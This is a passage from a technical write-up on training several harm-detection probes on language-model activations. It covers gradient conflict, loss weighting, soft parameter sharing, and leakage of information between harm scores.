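### Conflicting gradients

A gradient points in the direction that increases a loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. When two harms share parameters, each harm's loss has its own gradient with respect to those parameters. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define two gradients g_i and g_j as conflicting when their dot product is negative. If the gradients conflict, a small step against one harm's gradient lowers that harm's loss but raises the other's.

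Conflict can occur in a shared matrix U, or in a single probe that serves several harms, but not between separate linear heads.

Their method, PCGrad, changes conflicting gradients before combining them. If g_i·g_j < 0, it replaces g_i with

g_i − (g_i·g_j / |g_j|²) g_j,

which removes the part of g_i that opposes g_j. It treats g_j the same way, using the original g_i, and adds the results. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

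Suppose the shared layer has only two weights, the gradient for fraud is (1, 0) and the gradient for weapons is (−0.5, 1). Their dot product is −0.5, and the squared length of the weapons gradient is 1.25. The fraud gradient becomes

(1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4),

which is perpendicular to the weapons gradient. The weapons gradient becomes (0, 1), so the combined gradient is (0.8, 1.4), compared with (0.5, 1) for the plain sum.

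A small step of size η against a combined gradient G lowers harm i's loss by about η g_i·G. The table gives g_i·G for this example and for a second one in which the weapons gradient is three times as long:

| Weapons gradient | Method | G | Fraud | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 1) | plain sum | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| (−0.5, 1) | projection | (0.8, 1.4) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| (−1.5, 3) | plain sum | (−0.5, 3) | −0.5 | 9.75 |
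| (−1.5, 3) | projection | (0.8, 3.4) | 0.8 | 9.0 |

In the upper two rows the gradients conflict, yet following their plain sum still improves detection of both harms. It makes fraud detection worse only when the weapons gradient is much longer than the fraud gradient. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that conflict can be harmful when one gradient dominates and the loss has high curvature, but not by itself. Under those conditions, a step helps the dominant task less, and hurts the other more, than the gradients indicate.

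Projection also stops training when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because it removes both. For two convex losses, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the summed loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposite. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice because gradients from random batches are noisy. In the lock-picking example, though, every such text produces exactly opposite gradients. On a batch containing only one of these texts under both labels, the head's score would not change.

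The gradients for two harms can conflict even at a good compromise. At the minimum of the summed losses, the two gradients add up to zero, so they are equal and opposite unless both are zero. This conflict reflects a trade-off that remains under any optimiser. Gradient projection can change the route to a compromise, or which compromise training reaches, but it can't make one narrow layer ideal for detecting both harms.

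*Conflict-Aware Harmonized Rotational Gradient for Multiscale Kinetic Regimes* (2026), a paper on simulating physical systems, shows that PCGrad's main guarantee, that its combined step never opposes any task, holds for two tasks but not for more. Even with two conflicting tasks, PCGrad's progress along each gradient is proportional to that gradient's length, so it favors the longer one. Operators using it for 14 harms would therefore still have to monitor the gradients' relative sizes.

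Memory and computing time limit gradient projection in large models, but they shouldn't limit it in probes. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) estimates that PCGrad on 136 tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model would need 9,180 pairwise projections per step and about 816 gigabytes to store the gradients. A shared layer that maps 4,096 numbers to four has only 16,384 weights, so storing 14 gradients for it takes less than a megabyte.

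### Can a weighted sum do as well?

For two conflicting tasks, PCGrad's result is always a weighted sum of the original gradients:

(1 − g_1·g_2/|g_1|²) g_1 + (1 − g_1·g_2/|g_2|²) g_2.

In the first example above, PCGrad gives fraud a weight of 1.5 and weapons 1.4. With the longer weapons gradient, the weights are 2.5 and 1.13. PCGrad thus recalculates the task weights at each step and gives relatively more weight to the shorter gradient. Fixed weights chosen in advance might have the same effect.

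Xin and colleagues tested this with PCGrad and four other specialised methods. For each language pair, they trained models at many fixed weightings and plotted the loss on one language against the loss on the other. On French and Chinese, all five methods landed on the same curve as the fixed weightings. Several methods adjust the task weights during training, but in most runs the weights barely changed. Computing a separate gradient for each task also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5.

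The theoretical argument for fixed task weights is stronger for linear probes than for deep networks. If every task's loss is convex, each point on the best possible trade-off curve can be reached with some choice of fixed weights, so no other method can beat training to convergence with well-chosen weights. A single linear probe trained on several harms has a convex loss, but a trained U followed by heads does not, because the model multiplies U by the head weights. The experiments are the relevant evidence for that design.

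Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that the loss weights may not need tuning. They minimised the plain sum of the losses, with ordinary safeguards against overfitting such as early stopping, dropout or a penalty on large network weights, and no specialised multi-task method consistently did better. Their tests included a face dataset with 40 yes-or-no labels per image, a setup similar to a set of harm heads. They suggest that the specialised methods help mainly by reducing overfitting.

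A later comparison favours tuned weights over equal ones. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, trained networks on two or three vision tasks at a time and measured the average drop in performance relative to a separate network for each task. A negative drop is an improvement:

| Method | NuScenes | CityScapes | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal weights | 1.14% | 10.62% | 0.97% |
| projection (PCGrad) | 4.41% | 10.07% | −1.04% |
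| uncertainty weighting | 0.95% | 5.69% | −3.06% |
| best fixed weights found | −0.44% | −1.42% | −6.73% |

The bottom row has an advantage because it gives the best of 20 trials. Tuning still seems to matter a great deal on CityScapes, a dataset of street scenes. A separate network scored 66.7 at labelling the objects in an image. Equal weighting lowered this to 54.2, and the searched weights brought it back to 66.3. Equal weighting also improved another of the three tasks. An average over harms could hide a similar loss in one category.

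Yang and colleagues also trained models with 19 sets of fixed weights and found that the better models had task gradients of similar length. They used this and related measures in a method that chooses weights during the first fifth of training and then fixes them. The best version performed nearly as well as the weights found by search on all three datasets, in one run instead of 20.

Two papers from 2026 question whether gradient conflict is worth measuring. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to answer questions about coloured grids and to generate grids from descriptions, using 63 combinations of training method, data mix and random seed. The amount of conflict a quarter of the way through training had a rank correlation of only −0.20 with the final score, and the confidence interval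 included zero. Suppressing conflict to increasing degrees did not change the trade-off between the tasks.

Jiang and colleagues used a toy problem that ran on one laptop, so conflict might still matter in larger models. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) also found no benefit from gradient projection in a larger image-and-text model. The gradients in that model were already almost perpendicular, so projection changed little, and the main imbalance was in their lengths.

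*Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) reports that conflict between tasks predictably slows the reduction of training loss. It finds no clear link between conflict and performance on new examples, which is what matters for a harm detector.

Papers continue to report gains from new methods. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) describes one that beat equal weights on several datasets in which each image contains two digits or two pieces of clothing. By Xin and colleagues' standard, though, the method should be compared with tuned weights. They found that testing too few learning rates can change results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed, so a small gain over a lightly tuned baseline is weak evidence.

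None of these experiments used harm probes, but they suggest trying a tuned weighted sum first, and checking whether the harms' gradients differ greatly in length before changing their directions.

### Weighting losses by uncertainty

Searching for 14 weights by hand takes many training runs. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla proposed in 2018 to learn them along with the network by minimising

Σ_k [ L_k / (2σ_k²) + log σ_k ],

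where L_k is the loss for task k and σ_k is a trainable number meant to represent the task's noise. A large σ_k reduces the task's weight, and the logarithm keeps σ_k from growing without limit.

Setting the derivative with respect to σ_k to zero gives σ_k² = L_k, so the weight on task k tends towards 1/(2L_k). Tasks with a low loss therefore get high weights. This makes sense if a high loss comes from noisy labels, because labels the model can't predict then have less influence on training. But a harm that annotators find ambiguous would also get less weight, even if the operator considered it the most important one.

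Rare harms can also get weights that have little to do with label quality. If a harm appears in 1% of texts, a head that gives every text a score of 0.01 has a cross-entropy of 0.056 and a weight of 8.9, even though it has learned nothing about which texts are harmful. A harm that appears in half the texts and has a loss of 0.35 gets a weight of 1.4. If the rare harm's head then memorises its few positive examples, its loss falls and its weight rises further. An operator could reduce this problem by balancing positive and negative examples within each harm or capping the weights.

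*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) uses this weighting in a safety classifier called LEG, which classifies a prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words that justify the verdict. Both tasks use the same text encoder, and training updates the whole encoder, so LEG isn't a probe. The two tasks concern the same judgement, so they are more closely related than fraud and weapons are.

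To get labels for the words, Islam and Surdeanu asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini two leading questions about each prompt: why it was safe, and why it was unsafe. They kept the suggested words only if the model gave the correct verdict both times, and only the words that appeared in both answers. They then compared LEG with a classifier that used the same encoder but learned only the prompt labels. The F1 scores for unsafe prompts were:

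| Training data | Encoder parameters | Same dataset, alone | Same dataset, joint | Other two datasets, alone | Other two datasets, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 86 million | 87.4 | 86.6 | 66.1 | 71.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 86 million | 87.2 | 86.9 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| ToxicChat | 86 million | 76.6 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| AEGIS2.0 | 304 million | 87.4 | 87.5 | 69.0 | 74.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 304 million | 87.1 | 87.7 | 70.4 | 71.6 |
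| ToxicChat | 304 million | 74.5 | 78.6 | 71.1 | 72.8 |

The last two columns are averages over the other two datasets. Joint training lowered the smaller encoder's scores and raised the larger encoder's scores on all three familiar datasets. We would expect this if the tasks competed for capacity, but most of the differences are under one point.

Most of the large drop on ToxicChat probably came from a poorly placed threshold rather than from interference. The smaller joint model caught 89.5% of the unsafe prompts there but flagged many safe ones, and adjusting its threshold raised F1 from 68.7 to about 75.

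Joint training improved F1 on unfamiliar data in 11 of the 12 combinations of the two encoders, training sets and new test sets. Learning which words matter may have made the classifier less dependent on quirks of its training data.

It isn't clear how much the uncertainty weights contributed, because Islam and Surdeanu never compared them with fixed weights. They did test removing other parts of the loss, which gave extra weight to difficult examples. Even without those parts, the smaller model trained on AEGIS2.0 scored 67.7 on ToxicChat, versus 57.1 when trained on prompt labels alone. So the word labels seem to have helped here, whatever the effect of the weighting.

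### Choosing which harms to train together

Task grouping avoids interference by sharing parameters only among tasks that improve one another's performance. Finding the groups is difficult because even 14 harms can be grouped in about 191 million ways. A practical approximation is to train each of the 91 pairs of harms together, compare each harm's held-out score with its score when trained alone, and form groups from the pairs that helped. This would take little compute with stored activations and small probes. But a pairwise result may not hold in a larger group, so the final groups also need testing.

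Bingel and Søgaard trained ten language tasks in pairs, including identifying parts of speech, shortening sentences and predicting which words are hyperlinks. Joint training improved the main task in 40 of the 90 pairings of a main task with an auxiliary one. Sometimes only one task in a pair benefited. Hyperlink prediction, for example, gained from several other tasks but did not significantly improve any of them. Similarly, a harm with many labels might help a model detect a rare one without gaining from it. Grouping harms only when both improve would then discard useful training data.

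Bingel and Søgaard also tried to predict whether joint training would help without running it. Using the learning curves of the separately trained tasks and some properties of the data, they were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for always choosing the more common outcome. Gains were most likely when the main task stopped improving early and the other task was still improving. The study used the same settings for single-task and joint training, so better tuning might have changed some of the 90 results.

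A jointly trained probe's score is a better guide to grouping harms than a transfer matrix. Two probes can fail on each other's tasks even when one jointly trained probe would detect both, as the table of opposed components in the section on transfer shows.

There is some evidence from harm detection on which categories are outliers. Islam and Surdeanu removed four topics from LEG's training data and tested the 86-million-parameter version on them:

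| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Training on the other harms was almost enough to detect violence, disinformation and fraud. Copyright needed its own examples, presumably because a request for the text of a novel has little in common with a threat or a scam. The result comes from one randomly chosen set of topics, and it measures whether the classifier flags a prompt as unsafe, not whether it identifies the right harm. Still, it suggests that an operator should be cautious about tying a copyright detector closely to the others.

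### A common probe with a correction for each harm

Soft parameter sharing is less strict than grouping, because every harm can borrow from the others to some degree. For linear probes, Evgeniou and Pontil proposed a simple form of it in 2004. Each harm's weight vector is

w_k = w_0 + v_k,

where w_0 is common to all harms and v_k is the correction for harm k. Training minimises

Σ_k L_k(w_0 + v_k) + α|w_0|² + (β/K) Σ_k |v_k|².

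The number α sets the penalty on the common vector w_0, and β sets the penalty on the corrections v_k. In the simple picture, w_0 would mostly capture g and v_k would capture s_k. The form w_k = w_0 + v_k is a special case of Ando and Zhang's w_k = U a_k + v_k, in which U has one column and every a_k is 1.

For any given set of weight vectors, the derivative with respect to w_0 shows which common vector makes the penalty smallest:

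w_0 = β / (α + β) × (average of the w_k).

Substituting this into the penalty gives

(β/K) Σ_k |w_k − w̄|² + αβ/(α + β) |w̄|²,

where w̄ is the average weight vector. The method therefore pulls each probe towards the average of all the probes, and β controls how hard. Bingel and Søgaard describe the general idea as mean-constrained learning, and they regard hard sharing as a crude version of it in which some parameters must equal the mean exactly.

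As β grows, the corrections shrink to zero and every harm uses the same pooled probe, though each can keep its own offset b_k and threshold. If α grows while β stays fixed, w_0 shrinks to zero, leaving fully separate probes with an ordinary penalty on their weights. The operator can tune α and β on held-out data to choose how much the probes share.

The losses are convex in w_0 and v_k together, so the argument of Xin and colleagues applies. For given penalties, a special optimiser can't improve on training to convergence with well-chosen task weights.

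Soft sharing reduces the number of labels needed, but it doesn't make the detectors smaller. With 14 harms and activations of 4,096 numbers, training fits 15 vectors (a shared w_0 and one v_k per harm), or 61,440 weights, compared with 57,344 for separate probes. After training, the operator can add w_0 to each v_k and run 14 ordinary probes.

The method also depends on what counts as a negative example. If each harm's negatives are benign texts, a fraud example pushes the common vector w_0 towards what harmful texts share. If the negatives include texts with other harms, the same example is positive for one head and negative for the other 13. Most of its labels would then push w_0 away from g, and w_0 would no longer be a general harm detector.

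### How far to pull a harm towards the average

The right amount of pull depends on how much the harms differ and how many labels each one has. Consider a single entry of the weight vector. Suppose its true value varies between harms with a variance of 0.04, and the average over harms is already known. An estimate from n labels for one harm has a noise variance of 4/n. If the final estimate puts a weight B on the harm's own estimate and 1 − B on the average, its expected squared error is

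B² × 4/n + (1 − B)² × 0.04.

The smallest error comes from

B = 0.04 / (0.04 + 4/n) = n / (n + 100).

This is known as shrinkage, because it shrinks the difference between each harm and the average.

| Labels for the harm | Weight on its own estimate | Error, own estimate | Error, average | Error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.400 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
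| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.0036 |

With ten labels, the combined estimate is far better than the one from the harm's own labels but hardly better than the average, because nearly all the information comes from the other harms. At 100 labels, the two sources are equally reliable, and combining them halves the error. By 1,000 labels, sharing adds little.

With soft sharing, the detector for a rare harm is mostly a general harm detector. It may flag the rare harm well if g is large, but it will often confuse that harm with the others, because ten labels are too few to estimate s_k well. An operator who needs to know the category still has to collect more examples.

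These figures are averages over harms, and an unusual harm can lose. If its true value differs from the average by D, pulling it towards the average increases its error whenever

D² > 0.08 + 4/n.

Sharing hurts a harm with ten labels only if D exceeds 0.69, or about 3.5 times the standard deviation between harms (0.2). At 1,000 labels the threshold is 0.29, or about 1.4 standard deviations. A harm with few labels has to be very unusual before sharing hurts it, because the estimate from its own labels is so poor.

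For a copyright category with D = 0.8, the expected error rises from 0.40 to 0.53 at ten labels, and from 0.04 to 0.17 at 100. The relative increase is much larger at 100 labels, where the category's own data would have given a fairly good estimate. An outlying category with a moderate number of labels therefore most needs a smaller penalty or its own group.

In practice the operator must also estimate the variance between harms. With only 14 harms, that estimate would have a standard error of about 39% even if every weight were known exactly and the differences followed a normal distribution. One outlying harm can inflate the estimate and weaken the sharing for all the others. Comparing each softly shared probe with its separate version on held-out data is a useful check, though a rare harm will also have few held-out examples.

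### Networks that learn what to share

The w_0 + v_k model pulls every harm's weights towards the same average. Some designs from other fields learn during training which tasks should share with each other. *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) lists soft sharing, cross-stitch networks and mixtures of experts as architectural ways to reduce interference between tasks.

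A cross-stitch network, which Misra and colleagues introduced for vision in 2016, gives each task its own network and mixes their hidden layers. For fraud (F) and weapons (W), a cross-stitch unit computes

h′_F = c_FF h_F + c_FW h_W

h′_W = c_WF h_F + c_WW h_W

and passes the results to the next layer of each network. The coefficients are trainable. If c_FF and c_WW are 1 and the others are 0, the networks stay separate. If all four are 0.5, both networks receive the same mixture at that layer. Training can also choose unequal sharing, with weapons using fraud features while fraud ignores weapons features. This suits the one-way benefits that Bingel and Søgaard observed.

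The design gets large with many harms, since 14 harms need 14 networks and 196 coefficients at each mixed layer. A rare harm may have too few labels for its own network to learn anything useful, and then most of its performance has to come from the features it borrows. If all the layers are linear, the design is again equivalent to 14 linear probes, so the extra structure matters only through nonlinear layers or its effect on training.

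A mixture of experts instead has a common pool of small networks, the experts. In the multi-gate version, which Ma and colleagues published in 2018, each task has a gate that decides how much to use each expert:

z_k = Σ_e π_ke(x) f_e(x), with π_k(x) = softmax(G_k x).

Here f_e is expert e, and the gate's outputs π_ke sum to 1 over the experts. The head for harm k takes z_k as input. The heads for fraud and financial crime might come to rely on the same expert while the privacy head uses another, so the model can form overlapping groups of harms without anyone specifying them.

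The gates must also be learned from labelled examples. With four experts and activations of 4,096 numbers, 14 linear gates have 229,376 weights, four times as many as 14 separate probes. For a harm with 50 examples, the gate could overfit more than the head does. A smaller gate that doesn't take the text as input learns only four numbers per harm, 56 in total. Training can still determine which experts the harms share, but each harm then uses the same mixture for every text.

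A third design separates shared features from private ones. The head for harm k reads a shared part, U_0ᵀx, and a private part, U_kᵀx, which is trained only on that harm's labels. A harm with many labels can use its private part to represent s_k, while a rare one relies mostly on U_0. If the shared part has four dimensions and each private part has one, the 14 harms need about 73,800 weights. This design saves no parameters, so the private parts need a penalty to keep them from learning everything separately.

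Designers often add a second penalty, |U_0ᵀU_k|², which is zero when the shared and private directions are perpendicular. It discourages the private part from duplicating what the shared part contains, but it doesn't stop the shared part from carrying information about particular harms. If a direction that separates fraud from weapons lowers the total loss, training may well put it in the shared part, where every head can use it. Removing that information requires a different penalty, such as adversarial training against a classifier that identifies the harm from the shared features.

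## When does one harm detector pick up information about another?

When several heads read the same shared layer, the fraud head's score may end up carrying information about weapons. Researchers call this leakage, but they use the same word for several other problems that have different causes. Four problems matter for a set of harm detectors:

| Problem | What happens | Can it happen with separate probes on fixed activations? |
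|---|---|---|
| cross-category false alarm | the fraud head fires on a weapons request | yes |
| leakage between tasks | the fraud score carries more information about weapons than the true fraud label does | yes |
| test contamination | a text in the fraud test set is also in the weapons training set and influences the features that the fraud head reads | hardly; it needs a trained shared layer or another step fitted to all the data |
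| attribute leakage | features kept for harm detection reveal something else, such as who wrote the text | yes, if the operator stores the activations |

### A head that fires on the wrong harm

The simple picture of a common component g and category components s_k shows how a cross-category false alarm arises. Take two harms, A and B, and measure activations from the benign average, so that benign text sits at 0. Let g have squared length 3, let s_A and s_B each have squared length 1, and let all three be orthogonal. As before, training head A against benign text gives the direction g + s_A. The average scores are then

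A: (g + s_A)·(g + s_A) = 3 + 1 = 4

B: (g + s_A)·(g + s_B) = 3

benign text: 0.

The best threshold for separating A from benign text is 2, halfway between their scores. At that threshold, the head also fires on B. This isn't a failure of training, because the training data contained no examples of B that would have taught the head to score them low.

Suppose prompts also scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The head's direction has length 2, so its scores have a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 2, head A flags 98% of A, 84% of B and 2% of benign text. Raising the threshold to 3.5 lowers the share of B it flags to 31%, but also lowers the share of A to 69%. The problem is worse for a rare harm. If B is 100 times as common as A, about 99% of the harmful texts flagged at a threshold of 2 are B.

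A head that uses only s_A scores 1 on average for A and 0 for both B and benign text, so it is no more likely to fire on B than on benign text. But it is a weaker detector than the head that also uses g. With the same scatter and a threshold of 0.5, it catches 84% of A and flags 16% of benign text, about seven times as much benign text as the other head flags.

It also can't help with a harm that nobody trained for. Let harm C have the shift g + s_C, where s_C is orthogonal to everything else. Heads along s_A and s_B both give C an average score of 0, the same as benign text. The head along g + s_A gives C an average score of 3 and catches 84% of it, because it includes the shared component g, which also makes it fire on B.

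The false alarms on B matter when the operator handles different flags differently. If every flag leads to a refusal, it makes no difference which head fired. But if a fraud flag sends the conversation to a fraud team or adds to a count of fraud attempts, it is an error for the fraud head to fire on weapons requests.

A harm detector can pick up information about another harm without a trained shared layer, even if it is an ordinary logistic probe. A very narrow shared layer makes this overlap worse, because detector heads that share a single dimension necessarily respond to one another's harms.

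### Information in the score

Leakage between tasks concerns everything that can be read from a head's score, whether or not the head fires. The standard way to define it uses mutual information,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. If X and Y are independent, their mutual information is 0. Let S_A be the score of head A, and let Y_A and Y_B be the true labels for the two harms. Head A leaks information about B if

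I(S_A; Y_B) > I(Y_A; Y_B).

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives this definition for the concepts in an image classifier, and it also applies to harms. The right-hand side is necessary because harms overlap. Many requests for help with identity theft involve both fraud and a privacy violation, so even a perfect fraud detector would carry some information about privacy violations.

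The example with A and B shows how the definition works. Suppose 80% of texts are benign, 10% are A and 10% are B, with the same scatter as before. The uncertainty about whether a text is B is 0.469 bits, and different outputs of head A remove different amounts of it:

| What an observer sees | Average for benign, A, B | Information about B, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| the true label of A | 0, 1, 0 | 0.016 |
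| the score along g + s_A | 0, 4, 3 | 0.21 |
| that score's flag at a threshold of 2 | 0.02, 0.98, 0.84 | 0.16 |
| that score's flag at a threshold of 3.5 | 0.00, 0.69, 0.31 | 0.028 |
| the score along s_A | 0, 1, 0 | below 0.016 |

The true label of A carries a little information about B because, in this example, a text can't be both. The continuous score carries about 13 times as much. Turning the score into a flag removes some of that information, and using the higher threshold removes most of it.

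False alarms and leakage don't always go together. A head that fires on every text raises a false alarm on every example of B but carries no information about B. If there were no scatter, a continuous score of 3 would identify B exactly, even if the operator set the threshold at 3.5 so that the head never fired on B.

The inequality can also miss leakage in a weak head, because the head loses some of the information the true labels share, and this loss can hide the extra information it has picked up elsewhere.

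### Why continuous scores leak

Most of the evidence on this kind of leakage comes from concept bottleneck models, which are mainly image classifiers. In these models, one network scores concepts that people chose, such as whether a bird has black wings, and a second network predicts the answer, such as the species, from those scores alone. This design is meant to let a person see which concepts led to the answer. A set of harm heads resembles the first network, and any program that combines their scores to decide whether to block a request resembles the second.

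In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested a concept learning model on handwritten digits. The first network scored two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the second used those scores to decide whether the digit was odd or even. The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the correct answer for both concepts was always "no" and gave no information about parity. They also finished training the first network before starting on the second, so the odd and even labels never influenced the concept scores. Without information about parity, the second network should have been right about 50% of the time, but its accuracy was 69%.

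A continuous score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so images on the same side of the boundary get different scores. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the images varied most, and that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect with four clusters of points at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a graph. The concept is true for the upper two clusters and false for the lower two, while the target label alternates between 0 and 1 from bottom to top. Knowing whether the concept is true therefore doesn't help to predict the target. But the concept score rises with height, so the four clusters stay in order and mostly separate along the score. A classifier that compared each score with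 its nearest neighbours predicted the target with 85.6% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the scores with yes-or-no flags, accuracy fell to 49.5%. On a version of the digit test, the same change cut accuracy from 67.3% to 50.5%.

A linear probe for harm has the same geometry. Its score w·x + b changes with any property of the text that moves the activation along w, and the probe's labels only determine which side of the threshold a text should be on. Two texts that are both free of fraud can get quite different fraud scores because one of them is about weapons. Separate probes on fixed activations can therefore leak, just as the digit network did even though it was trained without parity labels.

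Reporting the probability p instead of the raw score w·x + b doesn't, in principle, reduce the information a detector carries about other harms. The sigmoid keeps scores in the same order and can be inverted, so the mutual information stays the same. In practice, it squeezes high scores together near 1 and low scores near 0, where rounding or a second network with limited capacity may lose the differences. On an artificial dataset, Mahinpei and colleagues predicted the final answer with 74.5% accuracy from the true concept labels, 95.9% from raw scores, and 89.5% from scores passed through a sigmoid.

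Thresholding a continuous score discards information about the head's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which one of the two target classes consists of points whose concept is impossible to determine. A middling score identifies that class, so accuracy was 99.7% with scores and 51.9% with flags. This counts as leakage under the definition above, but an operator would often want to know how uncertain a harm detector is.

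### Many flags together

A single flag carries at most one bit, but a set of flags can carry much more. Mahinpei and colleagues made up meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of digit images and asking on which side each image fell. They then predicted parity for images of 0, 1, 6 and 7:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no labels | Accuracy from continuous scores |
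|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network given the images themselves reached 99%. With 100 concepts, the scores therefore carried most of the useful information about the image, although they were supposed to represent something else.

Mahinpei and colleagues measure leakage as the difference between the two columns, which grows from 3 to 14 percentage points. The 78.3% in the yes-or-no column comes from real information rather than leakage, because each random label reveals a little about the digit and together the labels narrow it down. If an operator keeps 14 harm flags for each conversation, the flags can form up to 16,384 patterns, so comparing them two at a time could underestimate what they reveal together.

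These experiments used small images and artificial data. Harm probes use activations with thousands of dimensions, and each probe measures only one direction in them, so the leakage percentages probably don't carry over. The geometric argument still applies to any linear probe.

### What joint training adds

Training the concept scores together with the final answer can cause more leakage, because information that helps with the final answer lowers the total loss even if it has nothing to do with the concept. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give a small example with two concepts and a final answer that is "yes" if either concept is true. The joint loss was

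λ × (loss on the concepts) + (loss on the final answer).

When λ was 0.01, the scores for the first concept resembled the final answer more than the concept. In harm detection, the equivalent would be a fraud score that rises whenever the system should block a request, even one about weapons.

High accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule this out. On a dataset of coloured 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues compared a model trained with λ = 0.1 and one trained with λ = 0.01. Both identified every concept correctly. They then gave each model's second network the true concept values in place of the scores. The λ = 0.1 model did as well as a network trained on true values from the start, but the λ = 0.01 model fell 67 percentage points short because it relied on information in the scores that the true values don't contain.

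Parisini and colleagues also measured leakage directly by comparing the mutual information of the learned scores with that of the true labels. They identified several causes:

- Putting too little weight on the concepts increased leakage. Raising λ reduced it, but only to a minimum above zero.
- Raw scores leaked more than probabilities. Since the sigmoid can be inverted, this difference presumably arises because the networks learn different scores during training.
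- Removing some of the concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, as the remaining scores took over the missing information.
- Using a linear second network for an answer that depends on the concepts nonlinearly increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested a jointly trained model that had labels for only two of three concepts. The model predicted the final answer with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.875 when using the true values of those two concepts. Each of the model's two concept scores also predicted the missing third concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, although the three concepts were independent in the data.

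Models with yes-or-no concepts had leakage close to zero in Parisini and colleagues' tests. But they also trained the two halves of those models separately, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of thresholding. Lockhart and colleagues' comparison is better evidence, since the main difference was whether the second stage received scores or flags.

Hard parameter sharing differs from joint training of a concept model. In a concept model, the loss on the final answer passes back through the concept scores and pushes extra information into them. Harm heads are normally parallel, so the fraud score isn't used to predict weapons. Weapons labels change the shared layer U, but only fraud labels train the fraud head's own weights. An operator who trained a final block-or-allow network together with the heads would be more likely to see the strong effects of joint training.

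Heads that share a representation U can still leak more than separate heads. If U is narrow, it may contain no direction that the fraud head can use to detect fraud without also picking up information about weapons. A wide U doesn't impose this limit, and it might reduce leakage if it makes a direction specific to fraud easier to find. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger in harm probes.

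### When the extra information helps

Researchers who work on concept models usually treat leakage as a defect. Parisini and colleagues describe a system that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. Whether the cancer has spread is not one of the concepts, but if the right treatment depends on it, the score for grade may come to carry that information. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the system's hidden estimate of whether the cancer has spread.

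Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are rarely complete. The main experiment uses photographs of 200 bird species and keeps only 22 of the 112 labelled attributes. A model designed to avoid leakage identified the species with 47.6% accuracy, while another model, with 500 additional activations that had no assigned meaning, reached 73.3%. Both recognised the 22 attributes about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.939 and 0.937.

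Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if the extra information makes up for what the listed concepts leave out, and if the information about each listed concept stays in a part of the representation that a person can change without destroying the rest. To encourage this, training also minimises the model's error when it is given the true concept values. With this addition, correcting the model's concepts improved its answers, and its most heavily weighted attributes were much the same as those of the model without leakage. For a typical species, 4.3 of the top five attributes matched, compared with 4.5 for two non-leaking models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the extra training term, only 2.0 matched.

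Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the evidence is inconclusive on whether leakage makes models less interpretable, partly because the critics don't say how they would measure interpretability. That is a fair objection to sweeping claims. But the model with 500 extra activations keeps most of its extra information outside the concept scores, so it is weaker evidence about models whose scores carry hidden information. The same training term also made some of those models respond properly to corrections. Even so, a score that mixes two concepts is hard to interpret on its own, however well the whole system performs.

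For harm detection, this suggests that the extra information should have its own output. Like lists of bird attributes, lists of harms are incomplete, and the one in the earlier example omits harm C. A general head along g would catch C without requiring the fraud head to respond to it. If the fraud score carries that information instead, a reviewer who sets the score to zero after deciding that a request isn't fraud may also erase the only sign that it concerns a weapon.

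Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections unreliable when new data differ from the training data, and that it may help a model learn shortcuts, but regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. These unresolved concerns matter more for harm detectors than for models that classify photographs of birds, because attackers deliberately produce unfamiliar requests.

### Test texts that reach the shared layer

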